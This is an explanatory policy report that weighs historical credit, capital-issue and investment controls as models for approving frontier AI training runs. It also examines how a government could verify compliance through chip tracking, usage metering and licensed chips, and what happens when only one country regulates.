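The estimates of lost productivity are less useful for judging AI approvals. Indian licensing covered ordinary products from soap to machine tools and prevented efficient factories from growing simply because officials thought the country had enough of what they made. An authority that judged only whether AI training was safe wouldn't need to predict demand and would leave most of the economy alone. Its mistakes could still be expensive, but the 22% gain from delicensing Indian factories can't be used to estimate the losses from delaying a frontier model or the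 harm that a refusal might prevent.

An AI authority would also find it harder to learn from its decisions. Indian officials could see that they had licensed too little cement when builders ran short, but nobody would find out whether a model would have been dangerous if the authority refused the training run. American researchers still disagree about whether requiring approval made heart surgery safer, even though they have decades of hospital records covering hundreds of thousands of operations and deaths.

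## What happened when governments controlled credit and new share issues?

A government can also limit investment by controlling the money for it, without inspecting each factory. It can require companies to get consent before they sell new shares or bonds, cap how much banks lend, or give banks informal guidance like that given to manufacturers by Japan's industry ministry. It can also steer money towards industries it favours by arranging cheap loans for them.

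Suppose a steel company wants to build a £10 million mill. If it plans to sell shares, an official can refuse permission. If it asks for a loan, it may find that its bank has reached its lending limit. In a country that favours steel, it might instead get the loan at half the usual interest rate. But if the company already has £10 million, it can start building without permission or a loan.

### Consent to sell shares and bonds

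The United States tried capital issues control in the First World War. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo wanted savings, workers and materials to go to the war rather than to projects that could wait. At his suggestion, the Federal Reserve Board set up a Capital Issues Committee in January 1918 to decide whether proposed securities were in the public interest. By late March, the committee had ruled on 157 proposals, worth about $300 million. It refused 15 and reduced the size of nine. More than half of the securities it reviewed only replaced old debt, so they diverted few resources from the war.

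A law of April 1918 gave the committee a legal basis and let it review any issue of more than $100,000 (roughly $2 million today). According to Financial History (2016), committees of Federal Reserve officials and private bankers in 12 districts reviewed the applications first. *War Finance Corporation* contains a statement on the original bill that describes a system of licences, but the final law had no penalty for companies that ignored the committee. Enforcement depended on bankers and brokers refusing to handle issues the committee had not approved. The committee stopped work soon after the war ended.

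Britain's system lasted much longer. In September 1939, the Treasury appointed a Capital Issues Committee with the same members as a committee that had advised on foreign transactions since 1936, according to The National Archives' *Capital Issues Committee*. A memorandum in the Bank of England's war history proposed barring everyone but the government from raising money in the capital market without the Treasury's permission, which would leave more savings for the government to borrow.

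After the war, the *Borrowing (Control and Guarantees) Act 1946* let the Treasury continue the control. The committee advised on each application, following the Chancellor of the Exchequer's priorities, such as exports and projects that reduced imports. In the early 1950s a company could usually raise up to £50,000 without consent.

That exemption weakened the controls in 1954, when the Treasury refused to let United Dominions Trust, a company that financed purchases by instalment (hire purchase), raise new capital. The Chancellor feared an excessive expansion of consumer credit. The Spectator (1954) objected that most of the company's money went to businesses buying equipment. The company had also helped the government sell state-owned road vehicles by lending to the buyers. About 170 new companies with capital of £50,000 or less had formed to provide hire-purchase finance, and together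 they could have raised up to £8.5 million without permission. The refusal therefore restricted one large lender more than it restricted consumer credit.

The act regulated borrowing, raising money and issuing securities, so it hardly affected companies that could invest from retained profits. Retained profits paid for most investment by British companies in those years. During the war and until 1954, the government could still stop these companies from doing most building work by refusing them a licence. Once building licences ended, control of capital issues mainly restricted new and fast-growing companies, which had fewer past profits to spend.

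In 1959 the Treasury gave a general consent for domestic borrowing and share issues, after which the Capital Issues Committee handled only applications from abroad until it closed in 1967. A separate committee under Lord Radcliffe, which had been reviewing Britain's monetary system since 1957, reported in August 1959. According to a speaker in Hansard, its report favoured keeping capital issues control for emergencies, along with ceilings on bank lending and limits on hire purchase.

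### The American credit controls of 1980

In early 1980, US inflation was above 10% and bank lending was growing at an annual rate of nearly 18%. On 14 March, President Jimmy Carter used a 1969 law that let him authorise the Federal Reserve to control any kind of credit. *Credit Controls* (Schreft, 1990) describes the programme and its effects in detail.

The Fed asked banks to keep loan growth for the year between 6% and 9%. It discouraged loans for takeovers and speculation, and encouraged loans to small businesses, farmers, home buyers and car buyers. Each bank decided which customers to refuse.

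The Fed also required lenders to keep an interest-free deposit with it equal to 15% of any increase in their credit card debt and certain personal loans. To lend another $100, a lender had to raise $115 and deposit $15 at the Fed. If it borrowed at 18% a year, funding the loan cost $20.70 a year instead of $18. State laws often limited the interest lenders could charge, so many card issuers added an annual fee or stopped taking applications.

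This requirement covered less than 5% of all credit in the economy, and the Fed expected it to have only a moderate effect. But consumers cut their borrowing and spending sharply. Consumer instalment debt fell at an annual rate of about 8% in April and 13% in May. Unemployment rose by 1.6 percentage points in those two months, to 7.8%, and the economy shrank at an annual rate of 8.5% in the second quarter, according to early figures. Kling quotes an interview in which Paul Volcker, then chair of the Fed, recalled people cutting up their credit cards and sending the pieces to the president. Car sales also fell, even though the deposit requirement did not apply to car loans.

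The Fed halved the deposit requirement in May and announced the end of the programme on 3 July. Consumer spending recovered in the third quarter.

It's hard to tell how much of the fall the controls caused. The recession had already begun in January, and banks' interest rate for their best customers reached 20% in April, which would have reduced borrowing anyway. The controls also raised interest rates at first by making banks' funds more expensive, so some of the effect of high rates was due to the controls. The recovery doesn't settle the question either, because the rate for banks' best customers had fallen to 11% by July.

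Schreft has better evidence that consumers reacted unusually strongly. Weak consumer spending accounted for 79% of the shortfall in output in the 1980 recession, compared with an average of 35% in American recessions since the Second World War. The forecasting firm Data Resources estimated that the controls would eventually reduce output by $23 billion and employment by 300,000 person-years. These estimates depend on the firm's model, but the controls probably made the recession worse.

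The government targeted consumers partly because they were easier to control. Businesses did most of the borrowing, but observers expected large companies to avoid limits on bank loans by selling bonds or short-term notes. Banks could also avoid holding extra reserves at the Fed by moving a customer's loan to a foreign affiliate and sending the affiliate the money for it.

### French lending ceilings

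France used similar controls for decades. From 1948 the Bank of France limited how much each commercial bank could borrow from it. In 1958 it began to impose direct ceilings on the growth of bank lending whenever it wanted to fight inflation. For example, after lending grew by 17.4% in 1962, the Bank of France limited growth in 1963 to 12% and later lowered the ceiling to 10%. A bank that exceeded its ceiling could lose some of its access to central bank money.

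Banks found ways around each limit. If the central bank lent them less, they could sell government bonds and lend the proceeds, so officials made them hold a minimum amount of bonds. In a summary of his research, Monnet counts more than 15 controls between 1948 and 1973, none of which lasted the whole period.

The tools kept changing, so Monnet (2014) used the central bank's archives in *Monetary Policy without Interest Rates* to identify six periods when officials meant to restrict credit. He estimates that 20 months after a restriction began, industrial production and prices were each about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been. Production started to fall by the second month. Most interest rates hardly moved, so the controls seem to have worked by limiting the amount of credit rather than by making it more expensive.

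The estimate's main weakness is that officials restricted credit because they were worried about inflation, and may have known things about the economy that Monnet's data don't include. French companies also had few alternatives to bank loans, and the government controlled movements of money across the border, so the same credit ceiling would probably have less effect in a country with large bond markets and foreign lenders.

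Officials knew that lending ceilings protected established banks and companies. Suppose two banks have each lent 100 million francs and may lend 10% more. If the first bank's customers want another 30 million, it has to refuse 20 million, even if the second bank's customers want only 5 million and half its allowance goes unused. When the Bank of France ended a set of ceilings in 1965, its governor warned that they discouraged "the dynamism of more active firms".

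Lending ceilings became permanent in the 1970s, and exemptions from them grew. Bertrand, Schoar and Thesmar (2007), in *Banking Deregulation and Industry Structure*, report that subsidised loans did not count towards the ceilings, so lenders authorised to make them could expand almost without limit. By 1979 these loans were nearly half of all new lending to the private sector. By 1984 there were about 250 subsidy programmes, and the Treasury was pressing state-owned banks to rescue failing industrial groups.

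From 1985 France removed its credit ceilings and most of its subsidised loans. Bertrand and colleagues used company accounts from 1978 to 1999 to compare industries that had depended heavily on banks with those that had not. In the bank-dependent industries, weak companies lost more of their bank credit and were more likely to close. More new companies entered, the largest companies lost market share, and employment rose. The old system had apparently kept weak companies alive and discouraged competitors from entering.

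The government also increased competition between banks and sold some state-owned banks, so the study measures the combined effect of the reforms. It can't separate the harm done by the ceilings from the harm done by cheap loans to failing companies.

### Guidance in Japan

From the 1950s until 1991, the Bank of Japan told large banks how much they could increase their lending, usually every quarter. This "window guidance" was not legally binding, but the large banks relied on the Bank of Japan for cheap loans and had good reason to comply.

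Other lenders could take customers the large banks refused, so the Bank of Japan extended its guidance to more lenders. By the 1980s large companies could also raise money by selling bonds at home and abroad. Guidance did not prevent the lending boom that led to Japan's financial crisis in the 1990s. But the Bank set generous limits for much of that boom, so the boom doesn't show what stricter guidance could have achieved.

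### Cheap loans for Korean heavy industry

Starting in 1973, South Korea's government used credit to expand steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It controlled the main banks, which lent to favoured companies at interest rates often below inflation, and it guaranteed loans from abroad. President Park Chung Hee wanted these industries for defence as well as exports. The drive ended in 1979, the year he was assassinated.

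The favoured industries gained a great deal. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) compares them with the rest of manufacturing before, during and after the policy. It finds that they grew and became more competitive internationally, and that the gains lasted after the policy ended. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) follows individual companies. It finds that 30 years later, companies that had received subsidised credit were still larger than those that had not.

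Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin found a less favourable result in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (2021). Output grew quickly in the favoured industries, and individual plants became more productive. But labour and capital were distributed less efficiently among plants, especially new ones, so overall productivity in these industries did not rise faster than in others.

An invented industry with two plants shows how these findings can all be right.

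| | Before cheap loans | After cheap loans |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A: resources used | 60 | 90 |
| Plant A: output per unit of resources | 10 | 11 |
| Plant B: resources used | 40 | 110 |
| Plant B: output per unit of resources | 5 | 5.5 |
| Industry output | 800 | 1,595 |
| Industry output per unit of resources | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Both plants are larger and 10% more productive, and the industry produces almost twice as much. But most of the additional resources went to plant B, which is only half as productive as plant A, so the industry produces no more per unit of resources than before. Lane would find that the industry grew, Choi and Levchenko would find that the subsidised companies stayed large, and Kim, Lee and Shin would find that the less productive plant grew most.

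The comparison with other industries may also overstate the benefits. If the banks gave cheap loans to shipyards and refused textile companies, shipbuilding would grow faster than textiles partly because textile companies could borrow less. Korea also gave its favoured industries tax relief and protection from imports, so cheap credit explains only part of their growth. The evidence that a government can quickly move money into an industry is therefore stronger than the evidence that officials choose the right companies within it.

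### China's debt limits for property developers

In 2020 China deliberately cut property developers' access to credit. The developers had borrowed heavily, and officials worried that their debt could threaten the financial system. In August regulators gave a group of large developers three debt limits, which became known as the "three red lines".

A hypothetical developer has assets of 1,000 billion yuan and liabilities of 850 billion, including 200 billion that buyers have paid in advance for unfinished flats. It has 100 billion in cash and 400 billion of interest-bearing debt, half of it due within a year.

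| Ratio | Limit | This developer |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities ÷ assets, leaving buyers' advance payments out of both | At most 70% | 650 ÷ 800 = 81% |
| Debt minus cash ÷ shareholders' equity | At most 100% | 300 ÷ 150 = 200% |
| Cash ÷ debt due within a year | At least 1 | 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 |

A developer that met all three limits could increase its interest-bearing debt by up to 15% a year. The maximum fell to 10% if it exceeded one limit and 5% if it exceeded two. A developer that exceeded all three, like this one, could not increase its debt at all. It could still delay payments to suppliers, because money owed to them usually didn't count as interest-bearing debt.

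At the end of 2020 regulators also limited the share of each bank's lending that could go to property. For the largest banks, the limit was 40% for all property loans and 32.5% for mortgages. This made it harder for some buyers to borrow while developers were losing credit.

Many developers had relied on new loans and advance payments to finish flats they had already sold. Evergrande, one of the largest, missed bond payments in September 2021, and the rating agency Fitch declared it in default that December. Sunac defaulted in 2022 and Country Garden in 2023. In the summer of 2022, buyers in many cities threatened to stop paying their mortgages because developers had stopped work on their homes. Measured by floor area, construction starts fell 11% in 2021 and 39% in 2022. The government made credit easier to get in late 2022, but starts continued to fall for the next two years.

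The limits were probably the immediate trigger, but not the only cause. They stopped the most indebted developers from borrowing more just when they needed new loans to repay old ones. Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang had already warned in *Peak China Housing* (2020) that China had built too much housing and that a slowdown could do serious damage. Covid lockdowns and a shrinking population also reduced demand. Researchers can compare developers that failed more of the tests with those that failed fewer, but the first group had more debt to begin with and would have suffered more from falling sales anyway. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much construction would have fallen without the limits.

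### What would this mean for AI clusters?

Controls on credit and share sales would affect the richest AI companies least. If a government had banned Amazon, Alphabet and Meta from borrowing or selling shares in the third quarter of 2026, they could still have paid for 72% of their combined investment from current income and used savings to pay for more. Microsoft could have paid for all of its own investment.

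A company like Anthropic would be much more vulnerable, but a rule limited to its loans and securities would miss the chips it leases. A government that exempted leases could end up like France, where lending outside the credit ceilings grew to almost half the total. To prevent this, the government would have to limit finance for the chips, whoever owned them. A bank can usually tell that a loan is for a data centre, but not whether a tenant will train a frontier model there, so the limit would also affect many harmless users.

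A sudden limit on borrowing could cause a financial crisis. Like the Chinese property developers, AI companies have made large commitments that depend on future income and new finance. If lenders refused to fund these commitments, suppliers could go unpaid, and a default could spread to companies that had guaranteed the leases. The limit might not even stop the training, because a bankrupt AI company's creditors would want to rent out or sell its chips, and another frontier developer would be an obvious customer.

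The government could reduce this danger by applying the limit only to new contracts and tightening it over several years. That would slow the growth of computing power but leave existing clusters running. The government would also have to define the affected loans clearly. In 1980 American lenders and consumers cut back even on credit that the rules exempted, and a vague limit on "AI finance" could also lead banks to refuse loans to ordinary cloud companies.

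The government would also struggle to decide when to loosen the limit. French and American officials could watch inflation, lending and unemployment every month, but an AI authority would have no comparable figure for judging whether the danger had fallen enough to let developers borrow again.

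## Could a government tell whether an approval was being obeyed?

A government that approved a training run today would mostly have to take the developer's word for how much computing it did. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's law, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary testing all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of them created an independent technical way to check those figures.

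Suppose an authority permits the example run from the first section. The developer may use 100,000 H100s at one site for 90 days, must stay below 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and must pause halfway for safety tests. The authority then needs to know where the chips are, who is using them, how much computing they do, and whether it is the work the permit describes. Evidence about one of these may be useless for the others. For example, an electricity meter can show that a site is busy, but not who is using the chips.

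### Where are the chips?

Sales records are a good start because so few companies make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to the facilities that house them, although it looked only for large facilities and couldn't order owners to answer questions.

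Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by spotting the cooling equipment. In one small test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity companies can also detect a 10-megawatt load that barely changes between day and night, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

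The chips could provide evidence too. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

Timing a chip's replies to a server can show roughly what region the chip is in, but not which building. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A slow reply reveals little about distance, because the network may be congested. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain security hardware that could sign the replies.

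The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips and make manufacturers report credible information about diverted ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism, which could be periodic inspections instead of signals. Rehman claims no legal expertise but reasonably objects that the inspections could be announced in advance. Eastland's sources say the bill has changed little in the defence negotiations.

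The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing. The committee's text covers chips sent abroad, so a permit system for American data centres would need a separate rule.

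### Who is using them?

A cloud company can check its customers much as a bank does, by asking who they are, who owns them and what they want the chips for. Under the November 2026 export rule, chip suppliers are already expected to obtain records of such checks. But each cloud company sees only its own customers, so the authority would have to combine the companies' reports.

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. H100s running at 40% of peak speed need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. A warning at half that total would come on day 15 of the example run.

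These checks don't help when a company like Google trains on its own chips. The authority knows who is using the chips, but no outside supplier can report on what the company does with them.

### How much computing was done?

Cloud companies already record chip types, hours, power and network traffic for billing and maintenance. Chip-hours give an upper limit on the total FLOP, but the actual figure depends on how efficiently the chips ran. H100s also have counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering.

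Software can estimate what kind of job is running from power, network and chip activity. In tests where operators cooperated, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That could still produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software was wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. These flags would help a government decide where to send inspectors, but they would be weak evidence for imposing a fine.

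A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would provide better evidence. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100, although Ansari suspects that protecting them properly would take more. The bigger problem is time, as Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years before enough chips have them. If chip companies started in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

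### Did the work match the permit?

The authority needs the developer's logs to check this. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training and records the data used between them. An inspector picks some of the stretches between copies at random, reruns them on trusted chips, and checks whether the results roughly match the saved copies. If 20 of 1,000 stretches are false and the inspector reruns 100, there is about an 88% chance of picking at least one false stretch. Rerunning a tenth of the example run would cost roughly $32 million to $65 million at the rental prices used earlier. Baker and colleagues warn that a false log might still pass, so inspectors would need further tests that researchers are still developing.

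Rerunning the logged work can't reveal work that was left out of the log. To find unlogged work, the inspector has to account for all the chips' time. The example site provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the logs cover 150 million and the chips were idle for 10 million, the developer has to explain the other 56 million, which is enough for about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Inspectors need no new technology to visit and check conditions such as the halt for safety tests. They can't be everywhere, so the authority would also depend on employees coming forward. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports with 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A similar reward for reporting violations of training permits could expose things that no meter records, such as a manager ignoring a bad test result.

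### Combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues designed a scheme for checking agreements between rival countries, but most of it would also suit a domestic authority. Inspectors would confirm that declared work was what the developer claimed and that it followed the rules. They would also look for undeclared work in known data centres and for unknown clusters.

They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

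A developer intent on breaking the rules would care most about the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false log but only a 30% chance of finding an unknown cluster, the 30% matters more. Three layers of detection that each had a 30% chance of finding the cluster would together have a 66% chance if they failed independently, and a lower chance if they tended to fail for the same reasons.

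The layers that rely on staff could provide some assurance fairly soon. The technical layers need much more work, and hardware security has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's hardware security technology. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

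Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are some of them:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, inspections |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Plausible, but no working prototype | Tamper-resistant meters, proof of how a developer trained a model, chips that stop without a licence |
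| Speculative | Chips that limit cluster size, training runs that several parties must unlock |

A domestic authority could rely heavily on the first two rows, because it can enter buildings, demand documents and prosecute people who lie to it. Countries that distrust each other would need to rely more on the last two.

### A chip that needs a licence to keep working

A renewable digital licence would let an authority enforce a permit through the chip itself. In a design that Ansari describes, it would work like this:

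1. The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the chip. The authority keeps the matching private key, which it needs to sign licences.
2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends this to the authority with a request for a licence.
3. If the permit is in force, the authority signs a message containing that number and an allowance of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. An old licence won't work, because its number is different.
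5. The chip deducts its work from the allowance and stops when nothing is left. In another version, it slows to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires.

A 30-day allowance for 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed is about 10^26 FLOP. If the authority withdrew the permit just after renewing the licences, the developer could still use all of it. Daily licences would reduce the allowance to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but then a day's breakdown at the authority could stop every chip.

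A licence could also control cluster size. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with chips on an approved list, after checking their identities. The owner would need a licence to add chips to the list, but a university with one small group of chips might never have to apply. This control would become less useful as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

Some of the technology needed to enforce training permits through chips already exists. Nvidia's H100 chip can check that its basic software carries a valid signature and prove to others what it is running. Intel has sold chips with features that customers unlock with a licence. But these products don't enforce training permits, and Nvidia didn't design its protections to stop an owner with physical access to the chip.

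Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip. The processor would monitor everything going into and out of the chip, and could block the chip if the owner failed to install a regular update, for example every three months. It could also halt a training run if the required tests had not been done. The processor would erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say a very secure one could take several years to develop.

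### Who would hold the keys?

The design by Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of countries set the rules. A single national authority could act quickly, but it could also threaten to switch off a company's chips because the company had displeased the government.

Sharing the keys helps only if no keyholder can block a renewal alone. If five bodies hold keys and any three can renew a licence, two of them can't shut a developer down by refusing. If all five must sign, each has a veto, so adding keyholders makes abuse easier. The authority would also need a rule for when a keyholder doesn't answer.

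Baker and colleagues describe a milder option. The developer would issue licences from a few designated chips of its own, and inspectors would monitor every message to and from those chips. Because the inspectors would know about each licence but couldn't refuse one, this would suit a notification rule better than prior approval.

### What happens as training gets cheaper?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year as training methods improve. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the factor is r, then after t years:

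compute needed = 10^26 ÷ r^t

The table shows how many H100s could reach that capability in 90 days, at 40% of peak speed.

| | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| After one year | 11,000 | 540 |
| After two years | 3,600 | 9 |

Nobody knows whether either rate will last. But even at the lower one, a site that satellites can find today could be replaced within two years by one too small for them to recognise reliably. Developers can also spread training over several sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training.

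In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold using broad tests of capability. If a new model matched an older one using a tenth of the compute, the panel could cut the threshold to a tenth. They also propose a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would limit the rule to the largest developers but miss dangers that come to require less compute. Baker and colleagues accept that checks on compute probably can't prevent a given capability forever. They see these checks as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before many others can build similar models.

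### Privacy, trade secrets and power

Monitoring would give officials information about what companies and researchers do with their computers. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only very large users of AI chips, which would leave out almost everyone. This limit would protect fewer people if the authority had to keep lowering its threshold.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect, since a stolen copy of a model could be worth billions. Inspectors could run their tests on a sealed computer that they control and that reveals only whether the model passed. The developer would control what left the room. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried broadly similar confidential testing with Anthropic. Ansari still expects stronger privacy to make thorough checks harder.

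The most serious objection is that a government able to switch off chips could use that power against critics, rivals or other countries. Ansari also warns that established AI companies could capture the system and that oppressive officials could misuse a chip register. Petrie and colleagues reply that several major countries could have to approve every rule, which would make it hard for any of them to pursue its own political aims. That requirement would do little to protect people under a purely national system.

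They also argue that chips that only verify claims, and can't enforce rules, would give governments no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out extensive surveillance. But watching every data centre by hand takes many people, some of whom may object or talk to the press, and automatic monitoring would need far fewer.

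## What would happen if only one country required approval?

A government's inspectors can enter a data centre in their own country but not one abroad. The main objection to acting alone builds on this:

1. If one country requires approval, its developers will train their models somewhere else.
2. Rivals in other countries will carry on as before and catch up.
3. The country with the rule will lose income, and with it much of its say in how people build AI.
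4. The dangerous models will exist anyway, so nobody will be safer.

The effect would depend mostly on which country acts. If New Zealand alone required approval, probably nothing would change, because no frontier developer trains there. An American rule would have a far larger effect, and could do far more damage, because most of the leading developers are in the United States. Two older cases show how quickly a regulated activity can move elsewhere.

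### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to make enormous numbers of guesses, and a correct guess earns new bitcoin. The hashrate, the number of guesses per second, measures the network's computing power. China's share was already falling before the government banned mining in June 2021, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China’s Bitcoin mining exodus*. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that declared mining in China fell to practically zero after the ban and that the world's hashrate dropped 38% in June.

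Between April and August the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. The migration by August was smaller than these figures suggest. Even if China's 46% had vanished and nobody else had added any machines, the American share would have risen to 31% (16.8 ÷ 54).

The world total is better evidence. It had almost recovered by December 2021 and reached a new record in February 2022, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Some of the growth came from new machines rather than machines shipped out of China, but the ban still reduced worldwide mining for only about half a year.

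Mining in China did not stop either. China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero in August to 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could build so many hidden sites in a month. They think many miners never stopped but routed their connections through other countries until they felt safer. In October 2025 the mining company Luxor still ranked China third in the world, with slightly more than 13.8%, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025).

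A mining machine can work alone, on a slow connection, wherever electricity is cheap. The chips in a frontier cluster have to exchange data constantly, so they are much harder to scatter or hide. Even miners ran into problems in the countries they moved to. Kazakhstan suffered repeated power cuts, raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners, and its share of mining fell to 13% by January 2022.

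### Foreign borrowers after an American tax

In July 1963 the Kennedy administration proposed the Interest Equalization Tax on American purchases of foreign securities to reduce the flow of dollars out of the country. The tax was equivalent to about one percentage point of extra interest, or $150,000 a year on a $15 million bond. American investors owed the tax, but they would only buy foreign bonds that paid as much after tax as American ones, so foreign borrowers had to bear most or all of the cost, as the New York Fed explained in 1968.

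Borrowers reacted before Congress passed the bill. Time magazine reported that sales of foreign dollar bonds in Europe rose from $10 million in the year before the proposal to nearly $100 million in the six months after it. New York bankers lost a $15 million bond issue by the City of Oslo to London. The Bank of England's *The international capital markets of Europe* calls the effective closure of New York the most important stimulus to the international bond market from 1963.

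The tax did not create that market. According to IFR's *The Syndicate, episode three*, bankers had completed a pioneering deal in London less than two weeks before the tax was announced. But the restrictions lasted until 1974, and by then London was years ahead.

The American government wanted foreigners to borrow less in New York, and they did. It had little reason to care if they borrowed from Europeans instead. An AI regulator has more reason to worry if developers train models abroad, because someone could still use those models to help attack a hospital at home.

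Michael Klein's *Capital Controls: Gates versus Walls* (2012) examined whether such controls work better if a country keeps them permanently. It compared 44 countries from 1995 to 2010. Some had "walls", which are long-standing controls on many kinds of foreign capital, while others used "gates", which are narrower and temporary. Klein, an economist, found little evidence that either kind had much effect, even though countries with walls already have the officials and reporting systems to enforce them. The groups did differ in financial and economic growth, but apparently because the countries with walls were poorer. The annual figures could miss short-lived effects, but they provide no evidence that a government could improvise effective controls in an emergency.

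### Could a frontier developer leave?

A large data centre is harder to move abroad than a bond issue, which needs only a few bankers and lawyers. A site like OpenAI's at Abilene costs $31.2 billion and needs more electricity than many grids can spare, so a developer could not rebuild it abroad in a few months. Singapore's pause on new data centres suggests that future projects move more easily than existing ones.

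A developer could easily avoid a rule that covered only training on American soil by renting chips abroad. Its engineers could stay in San Francisco and start a training run in Norway. Congress could instead require American companies to get approval wherever they train. The outbound investment programme already covers companies organised under US law in this way. To escape such a rule, a developer would have to reincorporate abroad and move its models, and its American staff might still be subject to the law. A government may also still examine a company's deals after it moves, as China did with Meta's purchase of Manus, which had moved to Singapore.

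Over several years, researchers might still take jobs abroad, and founders might start their next company in a country without the rule. Barnett notes that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so losing even a small number could matter.

Developers would also find it harder to avoid approval by moving abroad because so few companies make AI chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The United States could refuse chips to any data centre that took in a developer avoiding approval, although it would have to extend its licensing to countries that can now buy chips freely.

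### How much compute could one government reach?

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues gathered data on large AI clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). About 75% of the computing power in their data was in the United States and 15% in China. If those shares held worldwide, the reach of an approval rule would be roughly this:

| Who requires approval for training on their territory | Share of computing power covered |
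|---|---|
| The United States | 75% |
| China | 15% |
| The United States and China | 90% |
| Every country except China | 85% |
| Every country except the United States and China | 10% |

The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total and date from March 2025, so these shares could be far from accurate. They also understate how much the United States could regulate, because a rule for American companies would also apply to their operations abroad. All five developers in Epoch AI's newest estimates are American or have an American parent company.

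Other governments can, like the EU, use access to their markets as leverage, but that gives them little influence over a model that its developer trains abroad and never sells in those markets.

The United States also has some hold over Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute from data centres overseas and get another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. American enforcement could threaten both sources. The other 60% or so would come from chips that Chinese companies had bought legally or that China had made, and no American licensing authority could inspect those.

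### Can a lead pay for a delay?

China is further behind in chips than in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's chip policy, so he had a reason to stress the gap. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. AI changed quickly over that period, so the gap today may be different. The estimate also covers only what the best models can do. American companies have several times as much compute, so they can run many more copies of their models, including for research.

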